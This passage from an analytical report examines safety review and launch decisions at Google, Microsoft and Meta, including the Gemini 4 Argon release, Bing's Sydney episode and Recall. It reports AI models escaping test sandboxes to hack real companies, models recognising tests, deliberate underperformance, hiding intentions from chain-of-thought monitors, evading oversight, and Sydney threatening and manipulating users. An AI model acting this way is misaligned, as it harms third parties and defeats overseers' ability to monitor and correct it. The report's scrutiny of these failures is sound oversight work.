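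"In testing" could include safety testing, so Google's answer does not rule out a safety reason for the delay, but other evidence makes one unlikely. In July, when the model was already late, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios for *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that if a model reached a critical capability level and Google lacked appropriate safeguards, "then we would not be launching". She added that no model had reached that point, and cited evaluations that Google runs throughout development. If those evaluations included 3.5 Pro, dangerous capabilities did not cause its delay.

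On the available evidence, Google delayed 3.5 Pro because the model was not good enough to compete. Google also had little reason to hide a safety concern, since telling customers that a model needs more safety work is less embarrassing than admitting that it is bad at coding. A more ordinary safety fault, such as too many harmful answers, might still have added a few weeks to the delay without the engineers who spoke to reporters knowing about it.

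So a late launch is weak evidence of caution. It may not help reviewers much either. If developers keep retraining a model to improve its coding, reviewers have to keep testing new versions, and a result from June may not hold for the August version.

Four of Cai's sources said that Google's bureaucracy made it slower to release models than its rivals. They may have meant safety review, budget meetings, or both. In April, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees at a town hall that DeepMind had to move faster, as Anthropic pulled ahead with a preview of its Claude Mythos model. One engineer told Fortune of working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time".

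### The August 2026 reorganisation

On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind. He became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president and reports to Pichai. He oversees Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the teams behind the Gemini app.

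Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to start a company with his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat, and Google agreed to invest in it. Two other senior researchers, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, joined them as founders. Dean and Vinyals were Gemini's original technical leads.

Pichai wrote, "We have to accelerate all this work". Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) linked the upheaval to Google's struggle to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. One DeepMind engineer told Fortune that Google's usual solution when something underperforms is to "just do a huge reorg". Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned safety review in his message.

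The reorganisation nevertheless affects who can stop a launch. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for DeepMind. The forum that approves Google's model releases is part of DeepMind, so if a flagship release counts as a major decision, the executive responsible for releasing Gemini can also settle disputes about whether it is ready.

The change was smaller than the headlines suggested, because for most launches it formalised how Google already worked. Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year, and two said that Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to his deputies shortly after starting it in 2023.

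Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory that has to meet the launch date, so Google has lost a chief executive there who could have refused it. He founded DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize, and in July he had called for a standards body for frontier AI that would answer to the US government. Reuters had reported the year before that he worked against some projects that could have brought in new revenue, though his allies at Google rejected the idea that he neglected the business. As chair, he can still advise Kavukcuoglu, and he might still object publicly.

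Three engineers told Fortune that the reorganisation moved power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and reduced DeepMind's independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. But at a staff meeting the day after the announcement, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind to the corporate side of Google.

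### Ninety people move to global affairs

Later in August, news broke that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The Wall Street Journal reported it first, after seeing an internal email and messages from a staff discussion board, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September.

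This team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. If Google counted the team as nontechnical, it was using the word loosely. Testing for weapons risks requires access to each version of a model before the developers settle its final form.

Some team members feared that the move would compromise the independence of their research and make it harder to detect threats. They also expected to see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, which would make it harder to know what questions to ask. A few were alarmed enough to request transfers to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. A transfer request is stronger evidence of concern than an angry post on a message board, because it risks annoying a new boss. The refusal doesn't count strongly against Google, since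 letting everyone who was worried stay behind might have left few people to move.

The staff had other reasons to distrust management. In February 2025 Google dropped the limits on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles, so reviewers lost one of their clearest grounds for refusing a project. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

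Rivals also influenced Google's decision, since OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals. Anthropic kept its restrictions, and the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using Anthropic's products. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had spent over two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June after months of arguing internally against the deal.

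Google denied that moving the responsibility team would harm its safety work. It said that many teams worked on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". The internal email announced no cuts, and Google moved the whole team together, as TecnoAndroid's *Google sposta 90 dipendenti del team AI responsabile* noted.

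The staff would notice quickly if Google later cut the team, but a gradual loss of access would be harder to identify. The team could keep its formal right to test every model and still stop hearing about changes over lunch, or in the meetings where developers decide what to train next.

### Should reviewers work inside the laboratory?

In 2024 Pichai moved responsible AI teams at Google into DeepMind so that they would be close to the people building the models. Two years later Google moved a responsibility team out of DeepMind and said that this would also help safety.

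The best argument for keeping reviewers inside is that some dangers are only visible to someone who knows how the developers trained the model. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Google monitors this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. But if developers train a model to avoid setting off the monitor, it may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Google as saying that it avoids training its next flagship, the model of that name, directly against its monitors. A reviewer who works beside the training team has a fair chance of finding out whether that is true, while one in another division would mostly have to take the team's word for it.

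Moving the responsibility team to global affairs frees it from Kavukcuoglu, whom Pichai has told to move fast. This could even strengthen DeepMind's own review council, which evaluates the laboratory's research, projects and collaborations. King and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired the council before the move, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. If King moves with the team and keeps her seat, the council will have one chair who does not depend on Kavukcuoglu.

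Global affairs is an odd choice for independent review, though, because its staff spend their time persuading governments that Google can be trusted with AI. Those governments would want to know if reviewers found that Gemini gives useful help with a biological weapon, but a head of policy might well prefer to soften or delay the finding. Reviewers placed there would face pressure over the company's image instead of over the launch.

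There is also a respectable case for putting policy staff in charge. They know what Google has promised governments, and they have to explain broken promises to ministers. If they had been in charge of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, it might have come out on time. They also deal with regulators, who increasingly want technical answers that 90 specialists could supply.

On balance, the move looks unwise. It puts at risk the access that made working inside DeepMind worthwhile, and the team's new boss has a stake in what the reviewers find. Google's compliance office, where the company put its central reviewers in 2022, would have been a more suitable place for people whose job is to refuse approval. This judgement would have to change if the team delayed a release from its new position.

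### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026, Gemini and a Meta model reached the systems of outside companies during tests run by the contractor Irregular. In other cases that July, according to Blueprint for Free Speech, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta hacked into other companies' servers without any human telling them to.

To find out whether a model can hack, testers usually give it tools and a target and tell it to break in. They do this in a sandbox, a computer environment that is supposed to be isolated. If the sandbox has a way out to the internet, the model may attack a real company while trying to complete the exercise. More capable models are better at finding a way out that the testers overlooked, so the tests get riskier as models improve.

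Testers therefore have to check every connection beforehand, watch the model while it works, and be able to stop it quickly. This takes days of skilled work and adds nothing to the test results, so it is easy to skimp on when a launch date moves earlier. A company that wants its hacking tests done in half the time is taking a risk with other people's computers as well as its own product, though haste may have had nothing to do with the incidents in Irregular's tests.

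Developers hire outside contractors partly because they are more independent than staff, but the developer and the contractor can then each assume that the other has checked the sandbox.

### Gemini 4 Argon

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new flagship on 30 September 2026 as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". At first, only selected cybersecurity teams could use it, through Google's Fairwind Programme. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that some paying customers would follow, and then everyone else. Google also joined a voluntary US government process for giving officials access to models before release. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that Google would open Argon to the public only after finishing tests with government agencies and a small group of partners.

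According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Google wanted stronger safeguards in four areas first: misuse, monitoring for misalignment, sandbox security, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or file. Sandbox security was an unsurprising choice after that summer's incidents.

Google had released products in stages before Argon. Its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) had described expanding products in phases to allow time for safety work on different languages and regions. With Argon, the order of release depended on how much Google trusted the user.

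Google gave the trusted users a version of Argon without cyber guardrails, so that they could use its full ability to find and fix software flaws. The reasoning is sound, because a model that refuses to discuss attacks is not much use to someone defending a hospital network. But it made Google's choice of users the main protection. Axios had reported in July that Google's framework treats restricted releases to trusted biosecurity partners as "low-risk". If the same rule applied to Argon, Google would have classed a version without cyber guardrails as low-risk because of who was using it.

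Google then published far more about Gemini 4 Argon than it had about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out in October, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to safety on 13 October.

| Model | First users | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The public, March 2025 | Six-page card after three weeks; longer report in late June |
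| Gemini 3 Pro | The public, November 2025 | Separate report on dangerous capabilities |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Selected cyber defenders, 30 September 2026 | 14-page card and 217-page safety report, October |

The contents improved as well as the page counts, which are a crude measure because a company can bury a bad result in a long report. The Argon report has sections on independent external testing, the subject on which the British lawmakers had found almost nothing in 2025. The tests covered weapons risks, cybersecurity and manipulation. Google also assessed whether its models could escape human control and how far they were automating its own research. It found that they had not significantly sped up AI research as a whole, though they were taking over some parts of the work. This automation is worth watching because Brin had been pushing Google to put more resources into AI that improves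 itself.

Most importantly, Google could no longer rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the thresholds for significant help with major cyberattacks and for dangerous biological information. Argon might also be approaching a level at which a model could undermine or evade human oversight. Google monitors this ability under "tracked capability levels", a newer category that also appears in its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

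In July, King had said that no model had reached a critical level. The October wording is consistent with her promise, because Google said it had added safeguards in response. But Google itself judged whether they were good enough. The blogger thezvi thought the big laboratories' decisions had been reasonable so far, but pointed out that such broad judgements only work in a company with a strong safety culture.

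He also found the report frustrating. Google did not explain many of the scores well enough for readers to understand them, and it sometimes switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. The card stated that the red teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which is not very informative.

Google had trailed its rivals that summer, but Digital Trends reported that, by Google's own figures, Argon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on office work and on two of four coding benchmarks. Google had also claimed a lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro and had not waited then. A lead may have made waiting easier this time, but a likelier explanation is that Argon was more dangerous than earlier Gemini models and the summer's incidents had made everyone nervous. Competitors were also restricting their strongest models by then, so Google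 had less to lose by holding back.

The report is weak evidence of whether moving the responsibility team did any harm, because Google published it about a month after the move, and much of the testing must have started earlier. The next flagship model will be a better test of the new arrangement.

It will probably also be harder to evaluate. Argon recognised tests much more often than earlier models did, according to thezvi, who found evidence both for and against this affecting the results. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test can pass a long evaluation and still behave badly afterwards. Google sensibly looked for deliberate underperformance in its tests for weapons risks, but a model that is good at recognising tests may also recognise this check.

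## Microsoft: Bing chat in 2023 and Recall in 2024

Unlike Google, which built its own models and argued internally about whether they were ready, Microsoft got its most capable models from OpenAI, its partner since 2019. The two companies set up a joint board to review these models. Microsoft could still give users access to a model without asking the board first, as it did in 2022, even though having some reviewers from another company should have made review more independent.

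### The Responsible AI Standard and the joint board

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI writes the company's internal AI rules and oversees the Sensitive Uses reviews. Its main rulebook is the Responsible AI Standard, whose second version came out in June 2022. The standard requires teams to complete an impact assessment that sets out what their system is for, whom it could harm and how they plan to prevent that harm. The office relies heavily on people in the product groups to apply these rules. Each group has a lead and several "champs" who help their colleagues with the standard, and a corporate vice president is accountable for the results.

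These people know their products well, but they work for groups that have launch dates to meet. Microsoft's AI Red Team, set up in 2018, is separate from both the product groups and the teams that build the models. According to a paper by Microsoft (2023) for the British government's AI safety summit, in October 2023, eight months after launching the Bing chatbot, the company was still "implementing processes" to make sure that this team tested every high-risk generative AI product consistently.

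In the same paper, Microsoft described the Deployment Safety Board that it shared with OpenAI. The companies set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law required such a review. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one was supposed to go to the board before its first release or before a company deployed it in a product. Staff documented the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The evidence included adversarial testing and, "as appropriate", evaluations by third parties. The board's review also covered "model capability discovery", meaning finding out what a new model can do.

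Microsoft then ran its own second review on the finished product. This was sensible because a model can behave differently once it is connected to a search engine, and because the product team can add filters and measure whether they work.

The companies do not appear to have published the thresholds or what happened when they disagreed. A joint board needs a rule for disagreements because OpenAI developed the model and Microsoft ran the search engine.

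### GPT-4 in India, before the board had approved it

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times in June 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until March 2023. He had heard that Microsoft began the test without the board's approval, and that the board learned of it from reports of Bing acting strangely towards users. He said the board then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

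Kokotajlo's claim was second-hand, and Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied it, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. An early version of the Times article, which the NZ Herald also ran, contains only this denial, which made the claim look weak. Platformer's newsletter article *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called it Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint" and noted that Microsoft denied it.

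Shaw then reversed himself in a second statement, which appears in the later version of the Times article, reposted by the blogger JL (2024). "After more research," Shaw said, Microsoft had found that Bing ran "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of the model that became GPT-4. Microsoft uses "flight" to mean a trial on a limited group of users. Shaw also confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand and had approved them only later.

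Microsoft itself confirmed that it had skipped the review, and few claims about skipped reviews have evidence this good. The initial denial is worrying even if Shaw made it in good faith. If Microsoft needed research to find out which model it had shown the public a year and a half earlier, it kept poor records of its launches, and a review board depends on such records.

A partial excuse is that the board may have been fairly informal in 2022, and the people running Bing may have thought that a small trial didn't count as a release. In his first statement, Shaw said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 release in early 2023. The company's paper dates the board's processes to 2021, so the board presumably changed its form or name.

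That excuse is harder to accept if The New Yorker's April 2026 account is right. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the magazine's reporters drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, and found that OpenAI had advised against the test but Microsoft went ahead anyway. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

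Madhyamam's summary dates Microsoft's confirmation of the test to after the New Yorker article, but Shaw had already confirmed it to the Times in 2024. Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI advised against a test that was not disclosed to OpenAI's leadership, which is possible only if the advice came from lower in the company.

The New Yorker was mainly investigating whether people could trust Altman, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), and the Indian deployment has since hurt him more than it has hurt Microsoft. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the deployment was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss him briefly in November 2023. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about it in Musk's lawsuit in 2026.

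Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the same case. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reported her saying that Altman had once wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. From the description, this could be the same board. Musk owns a rival AI company and has good reason to want such testimony heard, but Murati gave hers under threat of perjury.

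In a 2024 statement to the Times, an OpenAI spokeswoman said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. The statement did not address India.

The trial was probably not very dangerous, since it mixed results from an early model into one search engine for a limited group. The precedent was worse, because Microsoft missed the review and got approval afterwards without delaying the wider launch. The people involved therefore had little reason to think the next review was compulsory.

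### Bing chat and "Sydney"

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum about a rude new chat mode in Bing. The chatbot had told the user "I am perfect and superior" and said it did not need feedback. Willison (2023), in *Items tagged bing*, pointed to the thread the following February and noted that it showed the same arguing and gaslighting that people around the world were by then reporting.

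The thread does not prove that GPT-4 wrote those replies. Microsoft told The Verge it had been testing a chat feature code-named Sydney in India since late 2020, with earlier models. Whichever model wrote them, a description of the fault was on Microsoft's website eleven weeks before the launch.

Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and began admitting people from a waiting list, about six weeks before Google opened Bard to the public. A few wrong answers could threaten Google's search business but would hardly threaten Microsoft's, which was much smaller. Microsoft estimated that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth about $2 billion a year.

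Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, called this kind of competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved.

Bing's problems were public within a week. Microsoft's demonstration contained errors, and by 15 February Willison (2023), in *Bing*, had called the chatbot possibly one of the most "hilariously inappropriate" uses of AI so far. It promised not to harm one user "unless you harm me first". *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) reported that it had also described itself as sad and scared. In the most famous conversation, which lasted about two hours, the chatbot called itself Sydney, discussed breaking its rules, declared its love for the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose and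 urged him to leave his wife.

A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the text before it. At the start of a conversation, most of that text is the developer's instructions, but after an hour most of it is the conversation. If the exchange has become hostile or romantic, the most likely continuation is more of the same. A comment on Willison's page compared this to a hall of mirrors in which the bot reflects the user.

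Microsoft acknowledged on 15 February that conversations of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. Two days later it limited conversations to five exchanges, with a maximum of 50 a day. The fix was crude because it also ended useful conversations and did not change the model. But it worked quickly, and Microsoft raised the limit to six within days.

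In its paper for the British government, Microsoft listed the limit among the steps it had taken to manage risk in Bing chat, along with filters, links to sources and a gradual release. Someone who read only the paper could easily assume the limit was in place at launch.

#### Why testing did not prevent it

Before the preview, Microsoft red teamed the model with OpenAI, then ran many rounds of red teaming on the Bing application. Some testers attacked it, and others used it as ordinary customers would. The company also built partly automated measurements for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), harmful content and unsupported claims, and repeated them whenever the product changed.

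These measurements suit a search engine better than a companion. One of Microsoft's standard metrics is groundedness, which scores whether a reader could verify an answer against its source. A true statement that isn't in the source counts as ungrounded. This is a strict and useful test of a single answer, but it doesn't measure how the chatbot will behave after an hour of questions about its feelings. Testing that requires a long conversation. Microsoft seems to have prepared more for attackers and people looking for information than for people who were just curious or bored.

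Still, Microsoft had two warnings, the complaint from India and one from OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had advised Microsoft early that year against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* called the warning prescient, and TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* gave much the same account.

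OpenAI had a commercial interest in the advice it gave Microsoft, because Bing's chatbot would compete with ChatGPT. The two companies were already irritated with each other. OpenAI had given Microsoft only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT when Microsoft was starting to build OpenAI's models into Bing, Business Standard reported, citing the same Journal article. Although the warning was good advice, Microsoft's managers may have taken it as a request to let OpenAI go first.

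Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of marketing Bing to consumers, justified the launch to Axios that month by saying, "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quoted the remark and criticised the approach. Mehdi had a point, since millions of users will always try things that a hundred testers haven't. But Microsoft had already released its chatbot to users in India, and it doesn't seem to have used the feedback a member of the public gave it there.

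Users also could not know which model they were testing until 14 March, when Microsoft confirmed that the Bing preview had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, according to GeekWire. OpenAI announced GPT-4 and published its system card the same day. That five-week wait for a card was longer than the three weeks Google later took to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Haste seems more to blame for Sydney than for any other chatbot failure of 2023. Microsoft could have limited conversation length before the launch, since it needed only ten days to do so afterwards. In Microsoft's defence, a waiting list kept the number of users down, and the fix arrived before most people could try the product.

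### Microsoft closes its ethics and society team

On 6 March 2023, a month after the Bing launch, Microsoft told the last members of its ethics and society team that it was eliminating the team. This was part of a round of 10,000 job cuts. Platformer first reported the team's elimination the following week.

At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers, who worked with product teams to turn the company's principles into specific design changes. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere and left about seven. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained why. He said Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were putting very high pressure on managers to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider,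 and he declined because the pressure hadn't changed.

This is unusually direct evidence that competition affected where Microsoft placed its reviewers in the organisation. Montgomery was a manager defending the decision, so he had no reason to exaggerate the role of speed. Scott, one of the executives pressing for faster releases, also co-chaired the Responsible AI Council, which made him one of the two most senior people responsible for making those releases safe.

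Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. Its later figures support this. In May 2023 it counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, more than a third of them full-time, and by the end of the year it counted over 400, more than half of them full-time. These are the company's own counts, and they include people for whom responsible AI is one duty among several, but Microsoft had not abandoned the field, despite what the headlines might suggest.

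Former members of the team argued that the numbers were irrelevant. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the rules, but product teams often did not know how to apply them, so the ethics and society team had shown them how. For example, before the release of Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures with an OpenAI model, the team warned in a memo that the tool could imitate living artists and damage their livelihoods. It proposed blocking the artists' names as prompts. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch in response to the concerns.

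Both versions could be true, since Microsoft may have made other changes. The loss of the team seems to have mattered less for Bing chat than for later products. By February 2023 the team had only about seven people left, and nothing suggests they had the authority to delay a launch that Nadella wanted.

### Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as the main selling point of a new line of computers called Copilot+ PCs. Recall took a picture of the user's screen every few seconds, and software on the computer indexed the text in each picture. The user could search for something half-remembered, such as a blue dress on a shopping site or a sentence in a chat, and go back to the moment it was on the screen.

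Recall's screenshots stayed on the computer, and Microsoft said it did not send them to its servers or train AI on them. Users could exclude chosen apps and websites. Recall did not otherwise filter what it recorded, and the company's documentation warned that it would not hide passwords or financial account numbers. Recall was on by default. Someone setting up a new PC could tick a box to open its settings later, but could not decline it on that screen.

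Unlike Sydney, Recall could cause harm even if its AI worked perfectly, because it collected months of a person's private life in one place. A thief, an abusive partner or malicious software could get all of it by finding one folder.

The computers were due to go on sale on 18 June. Recall was not yet available, but enthusiasts worked out how to switch it on in a recent version of Windows, and security researchers examined it. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, found that Recall saved the text from the screen in an ordinary database file that was not separately encrypted. Windows encrypts the whole disk, but that protects the data only until the owner logs in, and malicious software usually runs after that. Beaumont tried a common data-stealing program on his own machine. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to respond, by which time the program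 had copied his Recall data.

Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a free tool called TotalRecall that extracted Recall's database and screenshots and searched them on the user's behalf. James Forshaw, of Google's security research team, showed that a program could reach the files without administrator rights. Forshaw works for a competitor, but anyone with Recall could repeat his method. The British data protection regulator had meanwhile begun asking Microsoft about its safeguards.

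On 7 June Microsoft announced three changes. Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. It would encrypt its database and decrypt it only when the user had signed in with a face, fingerprint or PIN through Windows Hello, the company's sign-in system. Users would also have to confirm their presence in the same way each time they viewed or searched their history. On 13 June, five days before the computers went on sale, Microsoft withdrew Recall from the launch and said it would first go to volunteers in the Windows Insider Program.

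Microsoft normally gives new Windows features to these volunteers early. It kept Recall from them, presumably to preserve the surprise, and so skipped a test it was already set up to run. The omission is hard to explain by a general lack of concern for security, because on 3 May, less than three weeks before the announcement, Nadella had sent employees a memo telling them to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority.

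The redesign took much longer than five days. In September 2024 Microsoft described a version of Recall that kept its data and the software processing it in a protected part of the computer's memory, which the rest of Windows could not read. Users could remove Recall completely, and a filter, on by default, was meant to stop it from saving passwords, card numbers and identity numbers. Microsoft's attack team had spent months on the design, an outside security firm had tested it, and a team had completed a responsible AI impact assessment. The company did not say whether it had done any of this before May.

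Microsoft released Recall to volunteer testers in November 2024. The following month, a journalist at Tom's Hardware found that its filter for sensitive information recognised the payment pages of two online shops but still recorded a card number typed into Notepad. Microsoft made Recall generally available in April 2025, ten months late. Some objections remained after the redesign, because anyone who turns Recall on also records messages from people who haven't agreed to be recorded.

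### Why Recall was stopped before its release

Microsoft corrected Bing chat after the public had started using it, and Recall before general release. Outsiders found the problem in both cases, but in 2024 they had more time and better access. That may explain why the correction came sooner, though Microsoft may also have learned from Sydney.

Microsoft began admitting people to Bing chat almost as soon as it announced it, so the first outsiders to examine the chatbot were also its first customers. It announced Recall four weeks before the computers that included it were due to go on sale. Recall also ran on researchers' own machines, so they could open its folder and show everyone what was in it, whereas nobody outside Microsoft could inspect the chatbot on the company's servers. Had Microsoft announced the computers on the day they went on sale, it would have made the same discovery after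 customers' bank details were already in the database.

The products' faults also differed. Sydney embarrassed Microsoft, but some people liked it, and it drew attention to a search engine that few had been using. Nobody liked Recall's unencrypted database. Companies buy most of the world's office PCs, and their security departments could have blocked Recall. Competition also mattered less for Recall. Google was about to release its own chatbot in February 2023, whereas no competitor was about to sell a screen recorder, and the new computers could go on sale without one.

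Microsoft's product reviews failed twice in sixteen months to stop a serious fault from reaching the announcement stage. The second failure did less damage because Microsoft announced Recall ahead of its release. Announcing early is fairly simple for a company to do, though a marketing department that fears being copied will object.

### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft has since begun to build large models itself. In August 2025 its Microsoft AI division, which Mustafa Suleyman had led since 2024, presented MAI-1-preview, a language model it had trained from start to finish. In October a revised agreement with OpenAI gave Microsoft the right to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work) alone or with other partners. Suleyman announced a superintelligence team in November. He has said that Microsoft would stop developing a system if it might escape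 the company's control.

Microsoft also started offering Anthropic's models in Copilot, its AI assistant, in September 2025. A year later it was still selling OpenAI's most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, through Foundry, its service for developers (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*). Microsoft therefore now releases products built on models from at least three developers, including itself, and a different set of people has examined each model before Microsoft's product reviewers see it.

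OpenAI's models are first reviewed at OpenAI. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's advisory group and board committee may still check those decisions, but it isn't clear whether the joint board with Microsoft is involved.

When Microsoft uses its own models, it both develops the model and sells the product. Its specialists test the model, as they did with the image generator MAI-Image-1. Under its frontier policy, senior executives make the final decision on a model with dangerous capabilities. Suleyman does not control the Office of Responsible AI, which belongs to the legal and corporate affairs organisation under Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Google similarly moved its responsibility team into its global affairs division, but Microsoft's office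 mainly sets rules and oversees cases, and the red team that attacks the models works elsewhere.

The arrangement is simpler than the joint board, and makes it less likely that a misunderstanding between two companies would lead to a trial like the one in India, but it also removes the partner. The people who told Microsoft to slow down in early 2023 worked for OpenAI and had nothing to fear from Microsoft's managers, whereas an employee who gives the same warning about an MAI model will be giving it to the people who decide on promotions.

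Outside testers could fill some of that gap. In 2023 Microsoft said it was preparing for independent experts to red team any "new and highly capable foundation models" it might train, including tests for biological and cyber risks, before releasing them. This required little of the company at the time, because OpenAI was training the models that such a promise would cover. If Microsoft's superintelligence team succeeds, weeks of outside testing would delay the company's own flagship model while OpenAI and Anthropic are selling theirs.

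## Meta: automating product risk review

Google and Microsoft designed their own reviews and could change them largely as they liked. Meta has had less freedom since 2020, because a US government order requires it to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. In 2025 it nevertheless began handing most of its reviews to an automated system.

### Reviews under a federal order

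In 2011 Facebook, as Meta was then called, settled a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC had accused it of promising users that they could restrict access to their information, then sharing that information with outside developers. In 2019 the government alleged that Facebook had broken the order that came out of the settlement. This followed the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion fine and change how it handled privacy, according to *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (Protti, 2020). Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, was still in charge of the reviews in 2026.

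The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of any new or modified product that uses personal information before launching it, and to record whether it approved the product, approved it on conditions or rejected it. Riskier products, such as those directed at minors or involving health data, also need a written report on the risks and on any safeguards the company decided against. An outside assessor approved by the FTC checks Meta's privacy programme every two years until 2040. Meta can't remove its chief privacy officer for product without the consent of a committee of independent directors.

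The FTC's order does not require a person to do the reviewing, presumably because nobody in 2020 expected anything else. It also covers only privacy. Meta also ran "integrity" reviews of risks such as violent content and the spread of falsehoods, but the order uses "integrity" only to mean protecting data against loss or falsification. The order therefore left Meta free to change its reviews of harmful content.

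For several years, people made the risk review decisions. In an account from around the end of 2022, Meta described a group of specialists in law, policy, security and engineering who examined each project and decided what had to change before launch. If they disagreed, the question went to senior leaders and, if necessary, to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. A technical check then confirmed that the product team had built what it had agreed to. No update could reach users until the reviewers approved it.

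Human review under the order had problems too. The first outside assessment, which covered the six months to April 2021, found that the foundations of the privacy programme were in place but that its gaps required substantial additional work. The FTC cited this finding in its May 2023 *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, which proposed to stop Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed that no material gaps remained. Meta replied in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that the programme was working well and that total spending on it would exceed $5 billion by the end of that year.

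Outsiders can't tell who was right about the reviews, because the FTC blacked out that part of the document. The proposed ban does not appear to have taken effect. The FTC's case page, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), lists a later decision on whether the Commission had the authority to modify the order.

### Pressure for faster approvals

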